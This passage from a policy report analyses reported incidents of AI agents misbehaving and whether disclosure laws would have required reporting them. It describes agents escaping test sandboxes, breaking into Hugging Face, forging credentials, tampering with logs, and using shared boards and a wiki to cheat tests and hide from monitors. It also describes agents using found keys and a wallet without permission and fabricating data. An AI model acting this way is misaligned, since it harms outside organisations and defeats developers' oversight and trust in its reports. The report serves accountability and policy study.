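| 19 July | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster | An alert showed that its agents were misbehaving, with no visible link to Hugging Face | No change |
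| 20 July | The companies compared stolen credentials | Its agents were probably responsible | The agents were probably OpenAI's |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its part publicly | | |

Hugging Face had the better record of the attack, with more than 17,000 logged events, but could not identify the attacker from it. When the companies spoke on 20 July, Hugging Face reported that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files the same day. Because each company held evidence pointing to the other, a body that received early technical reports from both might have made the connection sooner, although OpenAI would have needed a reason to send one.

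### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had at least three opportunities to recognise the problem before its agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The first was in late May, about six weeks before the intrusion, when the internal team saw agents using the message board and the internet without permission. The second was on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to agents that were using the software service both to communicate and to reach other machines, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

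The third was the crash of 4 July. This time the responders took the service offline, removed the agents' credentials and told the software's maker, JFrog, about one of the flaws. Clearing the service also wiped the message board. The leaders handling the incident did not know that the board existed or what it meant, although responders had come across it the week before. Tests restarted on 7 July, and by the next day agents had rebuilt the board and regained internet access.

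This resembles the failures at Unisys and Blackbaud, where staff knew facts that never reached the people who had to act on them. OpenAI's leaders, however, were responding to an incident at the time. They treated it as a security problem in one piece of software rather than a problem with the agents' behaviour, so they fixed the software and the agents looked for another way out.

OpenAI has conceded much of this. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its blog post of the same day that they "should have". According to the blog post, OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. When OpenAI later tried the current version on the records, it found that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had improved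 the system with hindsight, so this result probably slightly overstates how well the original version would have performed. Even so, the delay was due more to OpenAI's choice of what to monitor than to the difficulty of detecting the behaviour.

Nearly everything known about the May warning comes from OpenAI itself. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from the AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), examined events from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower scope of 7 to 13 July, the period that OpenAI defined as the incident. Neither period includes May. According to Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards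 or its own investigation had worked. Their report is therefore weak evidence about what OpenAI's managers knew, although it is good evidence about what the agents did.

### SB 53 applied to the facts

The case clearly does not fit three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident. It comes closer to fitting the fourth, deception, than most public discussion has suggested.

**Theft of weights.** The agents took credentials, code and data. Neither company's account describes anyone copying a frontier model's weights.

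The damage from the intrusion was far below the $1 billion threshold in the legal definition of catastrophic risk. Hugging Face had the expense of rebuilding servers, replacing credentials and hiring investigators. The agents' conduct does fit the definition well, because they carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human supervision and evaded their developer's control.

**Loss of control.** OpenAI lost control of its agents, but their escape injured nobody. OpenAI might well have had to report almost identical behaviour if the agents had broken into a hospital's systems in search of test answers and seriously harmed one patient by delaying treatment.

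**Deception.** This category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, and it requires no injury. Greenblatt's summary (2026) describes agents that spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats, and that tried to tamper with logs. Agents also forged administrator credentials. These look like deceptive techniques, and at least the forged credentials subverted OpenAI's controls.

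One of the two remaining obstacles is SB 53's exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* seems to read the exception too broadly in treating ExploitGym as expressly excluded, because the test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. An agent that forges credentials to escape the test is doing something the test was not designed to elicit, though a developer could reply that a hacking test invites tricks of every kind.

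The law also requires that the deception show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and a developer could reasonably have decided either way on that harder question. OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can work around technical controls and take dangerous actions nobody directed. That statement would be hard to reconcile with a decision that the risk was not materially greater. But the agents were looking for test answers, the main model was never meant for customers, and OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models.

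If the deception category did apply, OpenAI was late, because the 15-day reporting period that began on 20 July ended on 4 August. OpenAI had published a great deal about the incident by then, but a blog post did not meet the requirement to report to the state and explain why the incident qualified.

### The hearing of 10 August

Two committees of the California State Assembly had already scheduled a hearing on AI and cybersecurity when the news broke. The hearing's background paper, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), describes SB 53 as requiring reports of incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. This description omits deception, the only reporting category that might have applied to the intrusion.

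CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026) provides a transcript of the hearing. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, asked Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services whether the state's reporting portal had received any reports. Snow did not give a number, but said that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

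He did not say which threshold. Bauer-Kahan listed the computing power used to train a model, the developer's finances, 50 deaths or injuries, and $1 billion in damage. She had earlier described loss of control as reportable only at that catastrophic scale, although a single injury is enough. Nobody in the exchange went through the four categories, and Snow gave no reason to think the deception category was not met. The investigators' findings about log tampering came out 16 days later, so his office may not have known about them.

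Snow also acknowledged that the state had learned of the recent incidents through voluntary public disclosure, not through a legally required report. His office had since briefed developers on their obligations, but more than seven months after the law took effect, it was still writing procedures for handling a report of an extreme AI incident. It was also reviewing the thresholds and would work with legislators to change them if necessary.

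Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary disclosures had probably given the state more information than SB 53 would. She was right about this incident, because SB 53 requires a few plain facts and OpenAI later published a 37-page technical report. But OpenAI chose what to disclose and when, and it disclosed its part only after another company had announced the break-in. If a victim never noticed an intrusion, or preferred to keep it quiet, possibly nobody would disclose it.

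OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, avoided classifying the incident, saying that "loss of control" had both technical and legal meanings and that he could not give a categorical legal answer until the investigation was over. He said this three weeks after OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack, but SB 53 does not force a developer to classify an incident sooner. Lindsay also said that OpenAI supports laws requiring developers to report serious safety incidents.

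The emergency office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, and it is sensible, because the state's AI safety officials would have little use for a report that an ordinary criminal had stolen OpenAI's payroll records. But the office did not address what was unusual about this incident. OpenAI's own models got past the controls meant to contain them and attacked a company that had no part in the test. An office charged with watching for dangerous AI behaviour would presumably want to hear about that more than any other kind of incident.

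### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also wrote SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. He told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in being proved right, so his claim is worth checking against the bill.

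SB 1047 would have required developers to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. An incident would have counted even if nobody was hurt, as long as it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of several ways, such as a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested or a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Critical harms included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain kinds of conduct, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, as well as other harms of comparable gravity.

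Two of these routes fit the Hugging Face case closely. Nobody asked the agents to attack another company, and the controls meant to keep them offline failed. It is doubtful whether the incident "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that the break-in revealed an existing risk without adding to it, and that Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure. However, the agents had practised on real systems, shared working methods with each other, and reached credentials that opened further systems. The bill also covered only models that exceeded 10^26 operations, the threshold SB 53 uses, and cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI's research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that alone does not establish its cost.

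Wiener is probably right, but the bill would still have left room for dispute. Whether a report would have been useful depends on which event OpenAI had to report. The table assumes that each event qualified and gives the reporting deadlines under SB 53 (15 days) and SB 1047 (72 hours).

| Start of the reporting period | 15 days | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May, when a team saw forbidden internet access | 10 June | 29 May |
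| 27 June, when responders traced the network alert | 12 July | 30 June |
| 5 July, when responders found the administrator-level break-in | 20 July | 8 July |
| 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face | 4 August | 23 July |

The agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. A 72-hour deadline counted from any of the first three events would have required a report before then, while a 15-day deadline would have done so only if counted from the May event. If counted from the last event, even SB 1047's deadline would have fallen two days after OpenAI's public announcement.

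OpenAI would also have been least likely to report the earlier events. In late May an agent got online without permission and apparently harmed nobody. To treat this as reportable, the staff who saw it would have had to recognise that it increased the risk of mass casualties, and a month later their colleagues did not think a similar problem justified even stopping a test. A rule that listed escape from a test environment as a reportable event would have been easier for them to apply.

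SB 1047's requirement for annual outside audits might have mattered more than its reporting rule. An auditor might have asked why the monitoring system did not cover tests run with safeguards off. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, makes this case for audits in Mission Local's article, though nobody can know whether an auditor would have raised that question before July. The bill would also have required the ability to shut a model down, but that would have done little here, because OpenAI was able to stop the tests as soon as it decided to.

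The governor's office answered that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public false confidence, according to KQED. That objection is fair, but SB 53 is also limited to large models.

### No duty under securities law

Neither company had to file anything under Item 1.05, because neither was listed. JFrog is listed, but the agents exploited flaws in a copy of its software that OpenAI ran on its own machines, so their attack on that copy was not an incident on JFrog's information systems.

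If OpenAI had been listed, the intrusion would have met the SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident even without counting the damage to Hugging Face. The agents took over parts of OpenAI's own research systems, reached stored secrets and briefly exposed some internal infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI would have had to decide whether this was material. It found no effect on customer data or on its products, which weighs against materiality. But it shut down a family of research models, delayed its largest planned training run and faced a likely state investigation, and reasonable investors would probably have wanted to know. If OpenAI had decided on Monday 20 July that the incident was material, the filing would have been due on Friday 24 July. OpenAI published its first statement (OpenAI, 2026) on Tuesday 21 July.

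Disclosure under securities law would therefore have been as fast as the voluntary disclosure but hardly better. The law also would not have required OpenAI to disclose the warnings in May and June, because they had cost the company almost nothing at the time.

### California's investigation and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the subpoena covers the Hugging Face intrusion and other incidents involving OpenAI's models. OpenAI replied that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards and notified the affected organisations.

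Other states also sought answers, and the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces a coalition of 15 states. It says OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, whereas OpenAI maintains that the model was for internal research only. The difference matters because "released" would make many people picture a product on sale, when the danger came from a model that no customer could use.

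On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and by letting agents into other organisations' systems. The second is that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community. Both claims rest on general laws that long predate frontier AI, so the state can pursue them without proving that the intrusion was a critical safety incident.

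Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. That amount is small compared with SB 53's $1 million maximum for failing to report, unless the court counts a very large number of violations. An order to change its practices would probably matter more to OpenAI.

NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state added that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The figure covers cases that OpenAI itself reported as losses of control,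 and it does not establish that each was as serious as the Hugging Face attack, involved a break-in, or affected anyone outside OpenAI. Some may have been as minor as an agent briefly using the internet without permission.

If the figure is accurate, a state with a law on reporting AI safety incidents learned the number from its attorney general's inquiries, months after the law took effect.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The complaint, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, describes OpenAI's subpoena responses as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*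 (2026) also reports an allegation that OpenAI knowingly developed models that deceive the systems monitoring them.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the independent report and to OpenAI's technical report and stronger safeguards, and said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. In the replies news outlets quoted, he neither confirmed nor disputed the figure of 80.

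Some of the state's case needs little proof, because OpenAI has published the dates of its early warnings and admitted that some of them should have led to a quicker response. It is much less clear that OpenAI misled anyone. To prove that, the state will have to show what OpenAI promised about its testing and what its staff knew at the time. An engineer's observation in late May proves little about what whoever wrote the company's public statements knew. The obstruction charge is also unproven, and OpenAI's account of its cooperation directly contradicts it.

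No court has ruled on any of these claims. If the case goes forward, the state can seek OpenAI's internal messages from May and June. The outside investigators were not asked to assess those messages, and the emergency office had no occasion to request them under SB 53.

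## Other AI-enabled intrusions and how they came to light

The Hugging Face intrusion became public because the victim noticed it and announced it within days. Few other AI-enabled intrusions of 2025 and 2026 became public that way. These other intrusions include cases where people used an AI model as a tool and cases where an AI agent got into someone's system, or misused someone's website, during a task that did not call for it. No US disclosure rule appears to have forced anyone to publish any of these cases.

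### The espionage campaign that Anthropic found

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a handful of confirmed break-ins among roughly 30 targets, which included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them, and notified authorities and affected organisations. It published its account on 13 November, about 60 days after it noticed the activity.

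The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small jobs that looked harmless individually, such as checking whether a password worked. The deception worked long enough for them to launch the campaign, but their sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting a network to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper, and the final choice of what to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

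The 80 to 90% figure may overstate the model's share of the work. Anthropic inferred that share from the volume and pace of requests and did not publish the calculation. Any measure of this kind gives the model too much weight, because a person can choose a target with one short instruction, and that choice matters more than a thousand routine scans. Claude also exaggerated its findings, reporting credentials that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results themselves.

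Outsiders cannot check much of Anthropic's account, because the company named no victims and published no network addresses or other technical traces that defenders could compare with their own records. Anthropic also sells the model whose abilities it was describing. These are stronger reasons to doubt that the attack was largely autonomous than to doubt that it happened.

### Who would have had to report the campaign

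Anthropic published voluntarily. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, and the company was not yet listed.

Anthropic might have had no duty to report this campaign even if SB 53 had been in force and the hackers had stolen $2 billion worth of trade secrets in one incident, because the law's cyberattack wording leaves out attacks that people meaningfully supervise. Anthropic wrote that people had "strategic supervisory roles" in the campaign, which would strongly support a developer's argument that it didn't have to report.

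The law probably doesn't cover the best-documented case of AI-run espionage, because the hackers gave their approval at the points where a person could have stopped the attack. That is roughly what people mean by oversight, although a regulator could argue that ten minutes of approval after four hours of work is not meaningful supervision.

A publicly traded victim would have had to decide whether the intrusion was material. It may have first learned of the intrusion from Anthropic, in which case receiving that message counts as discovery. It would then have had to estimate what the hackers took and how much the loss might cost, and the use of AI would hardly affect that estimate. Because Anthropic did not name the victims, outsiders cannot link any company's filing, or failure to file, to the campaign.

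The developer may have better evidence of the theft than the victim. At one technology company, the hackers had Claude search databases, pick out proprietary information and sort it by its intelligence value. Anthropic's records of that work could show the victim what the intruders thought worth stealing, even if the victim's own logs had expired. The records would need checking because Claude was prone to inventing results. Anthropic shared information with affected organisations "where appropriate", but neither Item 1.05 nor SB 53 would have required it to share these records with anyone.

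### The database theft that Sysdig recorded

On 10 May 2026 an intruder used a known flaw to get into an internet-facing copy of marimo, a program for writing and running code. In *AI agent at the wheel*, Clark (2026) reconstructs the attack from commands recorded by his research team at Sysdig, a cloud security firm. The intruder found two sets of cloud credentials, used them to fetch a private key, used that key to open eight sessions on a second server, and copied an internal database in under two minutes. Clark says the attack took under an hour, but his timeline runs to 69 minutes. The attacker is unknown (The Hacker News, 2026).

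Clark believes that an AI agent ran the later part of the attack, and he gives four reasons:

- The intruder requested particular tables from a database that nothing on the server identified, including one that did not belong to the kind of application the other tables suggested.
- A note in Chinese, meaning "see what else we can do", appeared among commands arriving rapidly from six network addresses.
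- The commands cut long results short and put markers between them, which helps a program read the output but is of little use to a person.
- The intruder kept using the output of one command, such as a password, in the next.

The first reason is weaker than Clark suggests. The intruder had asked for a list of the database's tables eight seconds earlier and could have read the name there. Clark also accepts that a well-written script might show any one of the formatting habits. Still, a prepared script would be unlikely to contain the note, and a person could hardly have worked that fast through six addresses. His conclusion is probably right, but he inferred it from evidence on the victim's side, and nobody has published records from whichever model was used.

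Sysdig published the case on 26 May, 16 days after the attack, though no law required it to. Clark does not name a victim or say whether the machines belonged to a real organisation or were decoys set up to attract attackers. If they were decoys, nobody had anything to report.

If the compromised systems belonged to a listed company, that company had certainly suffered a cybersecurity incident as the SEC defines it. Materiality would be harder to judge, because the intruder went for tables of users, access keys and other credentials, which are valuable mainly for the access they give. Even if the company replaced every key the next morning, the intruder might already have used one to enter a customer's system. The company could then reasonably but wrongly conclude that the loss was small, and it might not learn of the mistake for months.

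The attack fits SB 53's wording on human oversight better than the espionage campaign does. The work on the second server took 113 seconds, so a person could hardly have approved each step, although someone presumably started the agent and told it what to look for. But nothing suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. Nobody has identified the model, so no developer is known to have discovered anything it could report.

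### What the victim and the developer each miss

Clark's team had the intruder's exact commands, and without them he could not have argued that AI was involved. Many companies keep records of logins and network connections but not of every command. Such a company would have seen twelve requests for a secret key within 22 seconds, from eleven addresses. That pattern looks automated, but an ordinary script can produce it without AI.

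The hackers in the espionage campaign relied mostly on common, freely available security tools, which human attackers also use. A victim that found traces of those tools would have had no particular reason to suspect Claude, and would probably have learned of Claude's role only from Anthropic.

AI may also make it harder to connect one intrusion with another. Investigators often link attacks because a group reuses the same commands in the same order, sometimes with the same typo. Clark points out that an agent composes its commands for each target and so leaves different traces each time. If one attacker's intrusions no longer resemble each other, it will be harder for companies to consider related intrusions together, as the SEC expects, and for CISA to identify campaigns from separate reports, as it hopes to do.

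Anthropic, as the developer, could see what Claude did but not what people did with the results. It found signs that the hackers had passed their access to other teams for longer operations. Those teams could have used other tools to stay in the victims' networks after Anthropic banned the accounts. If one of them damaged a chemical plant a year later, Anthropic might see news of the accident without connecting it to Claude.

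### The German wiki

Developers can in principle see everything their own agents do during training or testing, but the cases from 2026 suggest that they often look for misbehavior only long after it happens.

In mid-May, OpenAI's agents began writing on DseWiki, a German-language programming site that anyone could edit, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents made more than 15,000 in roughly two months. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes them trading advice on cheating in OpenAI's tests, hacking, and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent directed the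 others to a backup page.

The activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the site. Researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective took this as a sign that OpenAI's staff had found the agents and shut them down. The researchers published their findings on Friday 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the episode the next day, after Reuters had also reported it.

The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* credits outside researchers with finding the agents by searching the internet. The public learned of the case through that discovery, but OpenAI already knew. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which is narrower than denying the employees' allegation about executives.

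OpenAI said it did not disclose the case because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA. The first reason is defensible because anyone could edit the wiki. The agents did not need to get past a password, so the episode may not count as an intrusion. The damage was mostly cleanup work for volunteers.

The second part is much less convincing. If a developer reports a dangerous behaviour once and leaves out later examples because they are similar, outsiders can't tell how often it happened. The wiki episode began well before the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI called "unprecedented", and both involved agents using a shared message board to help each other cheat. An earlier report might have led somebody to ask where else the agents were writing to each other.

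SB 53 almost certainly did not require a report, in part because nobody was hurt. The agents did discuss how to avoid monitors, but OpenAI could have argued that posts on an obscure wiki did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events.

The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but would not say when. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. It is unclear whether this one qualified, since the deadlines in the EU's code of practice concern security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* argues that the wiki fits neither category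 neatly. In the United States, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer.

### An exposed key and a borrowed wallet

On 25 May 2026 OpenAI found that one of its models had used somebody else's access key, a code that lets a program into an online service, without permission. The model had been answering a routine question about earnings in a California county and found the exposed key by searching public code repositories. When it still could not get the figures, it made them up and presented them as data from the requested source, as IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) recounts. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the discovery date.

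OpenAI published the case on 16 September, 114 days after its discovery, as one of six in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. No US rule required developers to report every unauthorised access by their models. Under such a rule, a 72-hour deadline counted from discovery would have fallen on 28 May and a 15-day deadline on 9 June. SB 53 did not apply, because nobody was injured and inventing figures does not subvert a developer's controls. The key's owner had arguably suffered an unauthorised intrusion, but a listed company in that position might not have noticed it and would very probably have judged it immaterial.

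The 114-day delay came partly from OpenAI's publishing habits, since the case was too simple to take that long to understand. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company admitted that it had often waited until it could put several cases into one report, or had added them to the documents that accompany new models. Under that practice, the date of disclosure depends on when OpenAI has enough other cases to report or a product to release.

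Also on 25 May, OpenAI found that an unreleased model had uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as its source. The Indian Express dates what seems to be the same episode to October 2025. If so, about seven months passed before OpenAI found the upload and almost four more before it published the finding. The upload involved no break-in, but a model that puts files online without permission could as easily upload confidential ones.

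Another of the six cases came closer to SB 53's deception category, although it too involved no intrusion. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of the model wrote instructions in their own working summaries to hide mistakes and misbehaviour from the user. OpenAI discovered this on 9 July. If it had decided that the behaviour subverted its controls and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, a report to California would have been due on 24 July. There is no sign that OpenAI decided this.

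In mid-October OpenAI added four more cases to a public list it had started after the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that all four dated from June and that the company had learned of three of them only in August or September. In one, on 26 June, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not provided and spent money from it to finish a task. The model's written reasoning includes a question about whether it had permission, followed by the conclusion that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI did not discover the incident until September.

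In another case, a model got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Its written reasoning also included ethical doubts. A second AI model, which graded the work first, did not consistently mark the behaviour as wrong, but OpenAI classed the case as critical once someone reviewed it. A developer that relies on such graders to sort its logs may therefore hold evidence of an intrusion for months before any person knows of it.

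### Government websites and RubyGems

OpenAI did not name the hospital data website, but it was probably Australian. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced in the autumn that OpenAI's technology had gained unauthorised access to a government healthcare statistics site on 18 June, apparently without compromising personal information. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that OpenAI acknowledged the breach. Days later, the company said it had notified dozens of organisations, including governments and universities, whose websites its models might have affected.

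The models had visited the websites of agencies including the SEC and the US Census Bureau. At the Census Bureau, an agent used login details it had found exposed online, which OpenAI conceded it should not have done. At the SEC, agents copied information that was already public. OpenAI found no sign that they had entered accounts or exploited a flaw, although it judged some of their behaviour inappropriate. Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites* attributes these details to The Washington Post. They are weak grounds for calling the SEC case an intrusion.

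Neither agency issues shares, and OpenAI was privately held, so the SEC's main cyber disclosure rule did not require anyone to consider filing a Form 8-K, even when the SEC found OpenAI's agents on its own website.

OpenAI was also investigating whether an agent had tried to get into a site run by the Education Department. The department found no evidence that its systems were affected. Outsiders can often detect odd behavior by an agent, but usually only the developer can confirm that the agent is its own. The research company Transluce, for example, saw suspicious activity at sites linked to the Navy, the Justice Department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but could not establish whose agents were responsible.

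Outsiders can sometimes find out more. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that a researcher, Kenneth DeGraff, had found that agents had used exposed keys to pull data from an FBI crime-statistics site. He traced one of the keys to an obscure page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The harm was slight because the database existed to publish crime figures, but the method closely resembles the one used in the California earnings case, which OpenAI had known about since May and published a week after Fortune's story.

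The agents' intrusion into RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, is potentially more serious. Programmers install packages from such repositories automatically, and the SolarWinds compromise showed how much harm an intruder can do by tampering with software that others trust. According to CNA, OpenAI acknowledged the intrusion only after third parties made it public. Nothing in CNA's account suggests that the agents altered any packages.

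### Late reports from Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI

OpenAI has had most of the attention, but the Indian Express reported in September that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also recently disclosed similar incidents months after they happened. The newspaper gave no dates or details, so its report doesn't show exactly how long each company waited.

Item 1.05 already applied to Meta. The Indian Express mentions no SEC filing by Meta about its incident, though one may exist. An Item 1.05 filing would be surprising, because an agent that misused an outside website for a few days would probably neither endanger Meta's own systems nor matter much to its investors. The same would probably be true of Anthropic, which was still private at the time, if a similar incident happened there now.

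### Who found the cases, and how long disclosure took

The table covers the ten cases with enough detail to compare. "Unclear" means that the published accounts do not settle the date.

| Case | Happened | First known discovery | Made public | Made public by | Discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude | By mid-September 2025 | Mid-September 2025, by Anthropic | 13 November 2025 | Anthropic | About 60 days |
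| Database theft | 10 May 2026 | 10 May 2026, by Sysdig | 26 May 2026 | Sysdig | 16 days |
| Exposed key, California earnings | By 25 May 2026 | 25 May 2026, by OpenAI | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI | 114 days |
| German wiki | From mid-May 2026 | By June 2026, by the wiki's moderators | Early September 2026 | Researchers and Reuters | At least two months |
| FBI statistics site | Unclear | Unclear, by an outside researcher | By 9 September 2026 | Researcher, through Fortune | Unclear |
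| RubyGems | Unclear | Unclear | By 16 September 2026 | Third parties | Unclear |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June 2026 | September 2026, by OpenAI | Mid-October 2026 | OpenAI | Two to six weeks |
| Hospital bed data | June 2026 | Unclear, apparently by OpenAI | Mid-October 2026 | OpenAI | Unclear |
| Census website | Unclear | Unclear, by OpenAI | Autumn 2026 | Press, with OpenAI's confirmation | Unclear |
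| SEC websites | Unclear | Unclear, by OpenAI | Autumn 2026 | Press, with OpenAI's confirmation | Unclear |

The developer seems to have found six of the ten cases first, and outsiders found two. The wiki's moderators, who were in effect the victims, noticed the posts by June but probably did not know what the posts were. It is unclear who first noticed the RubyGems intrusion. Hugging Face is still the clearest example of a victim that detected an AI agent and recognised it as one.

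Developers noticed more of these cases than they disclosed. OpenAI and Anthropic published four of the ten themselves. Researchers, journalists or other third parties disclosed five that involved OpenAI's agents, and Sysdig published the remaining one. OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks before outsiders exposed it, so better monitoring would not have made that case public any sooner.

The wiki case is the only one of the ten that a developer is known to have decided not to disclose because it seemed too minor. OpenAI may have thought the same of the exposed key in May, but it has also admitted saving up cases for joint reports, which is an equally good explanation. The number of cases that developers judged too minor and never published is unknown.

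Delays before and after discovery need different remedies. OpenAI took more than two months to notice the use of the wallet, and no reporting deadline could have shortened that delay. It then published within about six weeks. In the case of the exposed key, all of the known delay came after discovery, and a legal deadline could have removed nearly all of it.

### What voluntary disclosures cannot show about frequency

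By 16 October, OpenAI's public list contained 19 incidents. That total may not show how often the company's agents misbehave, since OpenAI warned against reading its September reports that way. CNA reported that those reports did not cover all known cases or the full range of severity.

Calculating an intrusion rate also requires knowing how many tasks the agents ran. Even when that number is known, selective publication can hide the rate. Suppose two developers each run a million agent tasks. One developer's agents break into 20 outside systems and it publishes every case, while the other's break into 2,000 and it publishes the 20 most interesting. Both publish 20 cases, although the second developer's agents break into systems a hundred times as often. OpenAI gives priority to new kinds of behaviour, so its reports will tend to leave out what its agents do most often.

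Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection that excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, includes 21 incidents from the documents Anthropic published with recent models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have recorded more of its incidents, so these counts don't show that its models misbehaved seven times as often. The compilers relied mostly on public reporting and cautioned that companies may have withheld or missed much more severe incidents.

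The dates are also misleading. Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, according to Forlini, but OpenAI was searching its logs because of the Hugging Face attack. It has since cut models off from the live internet during training and testing, so later agents had fewer chances to misbehave in this way. Its agents may also have behaved unusually badly in May and June.

California's lawsuit alleges more than 80 losses of control, which is the best evidence that the list is incomplete, although the two totals may cover different things. OpenAI expected its review of past activity to take months and lead to further notifications, so the number of known cases from May and June will probably keep growing into 2027.

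## Studies that test reporting criteria against real incidents

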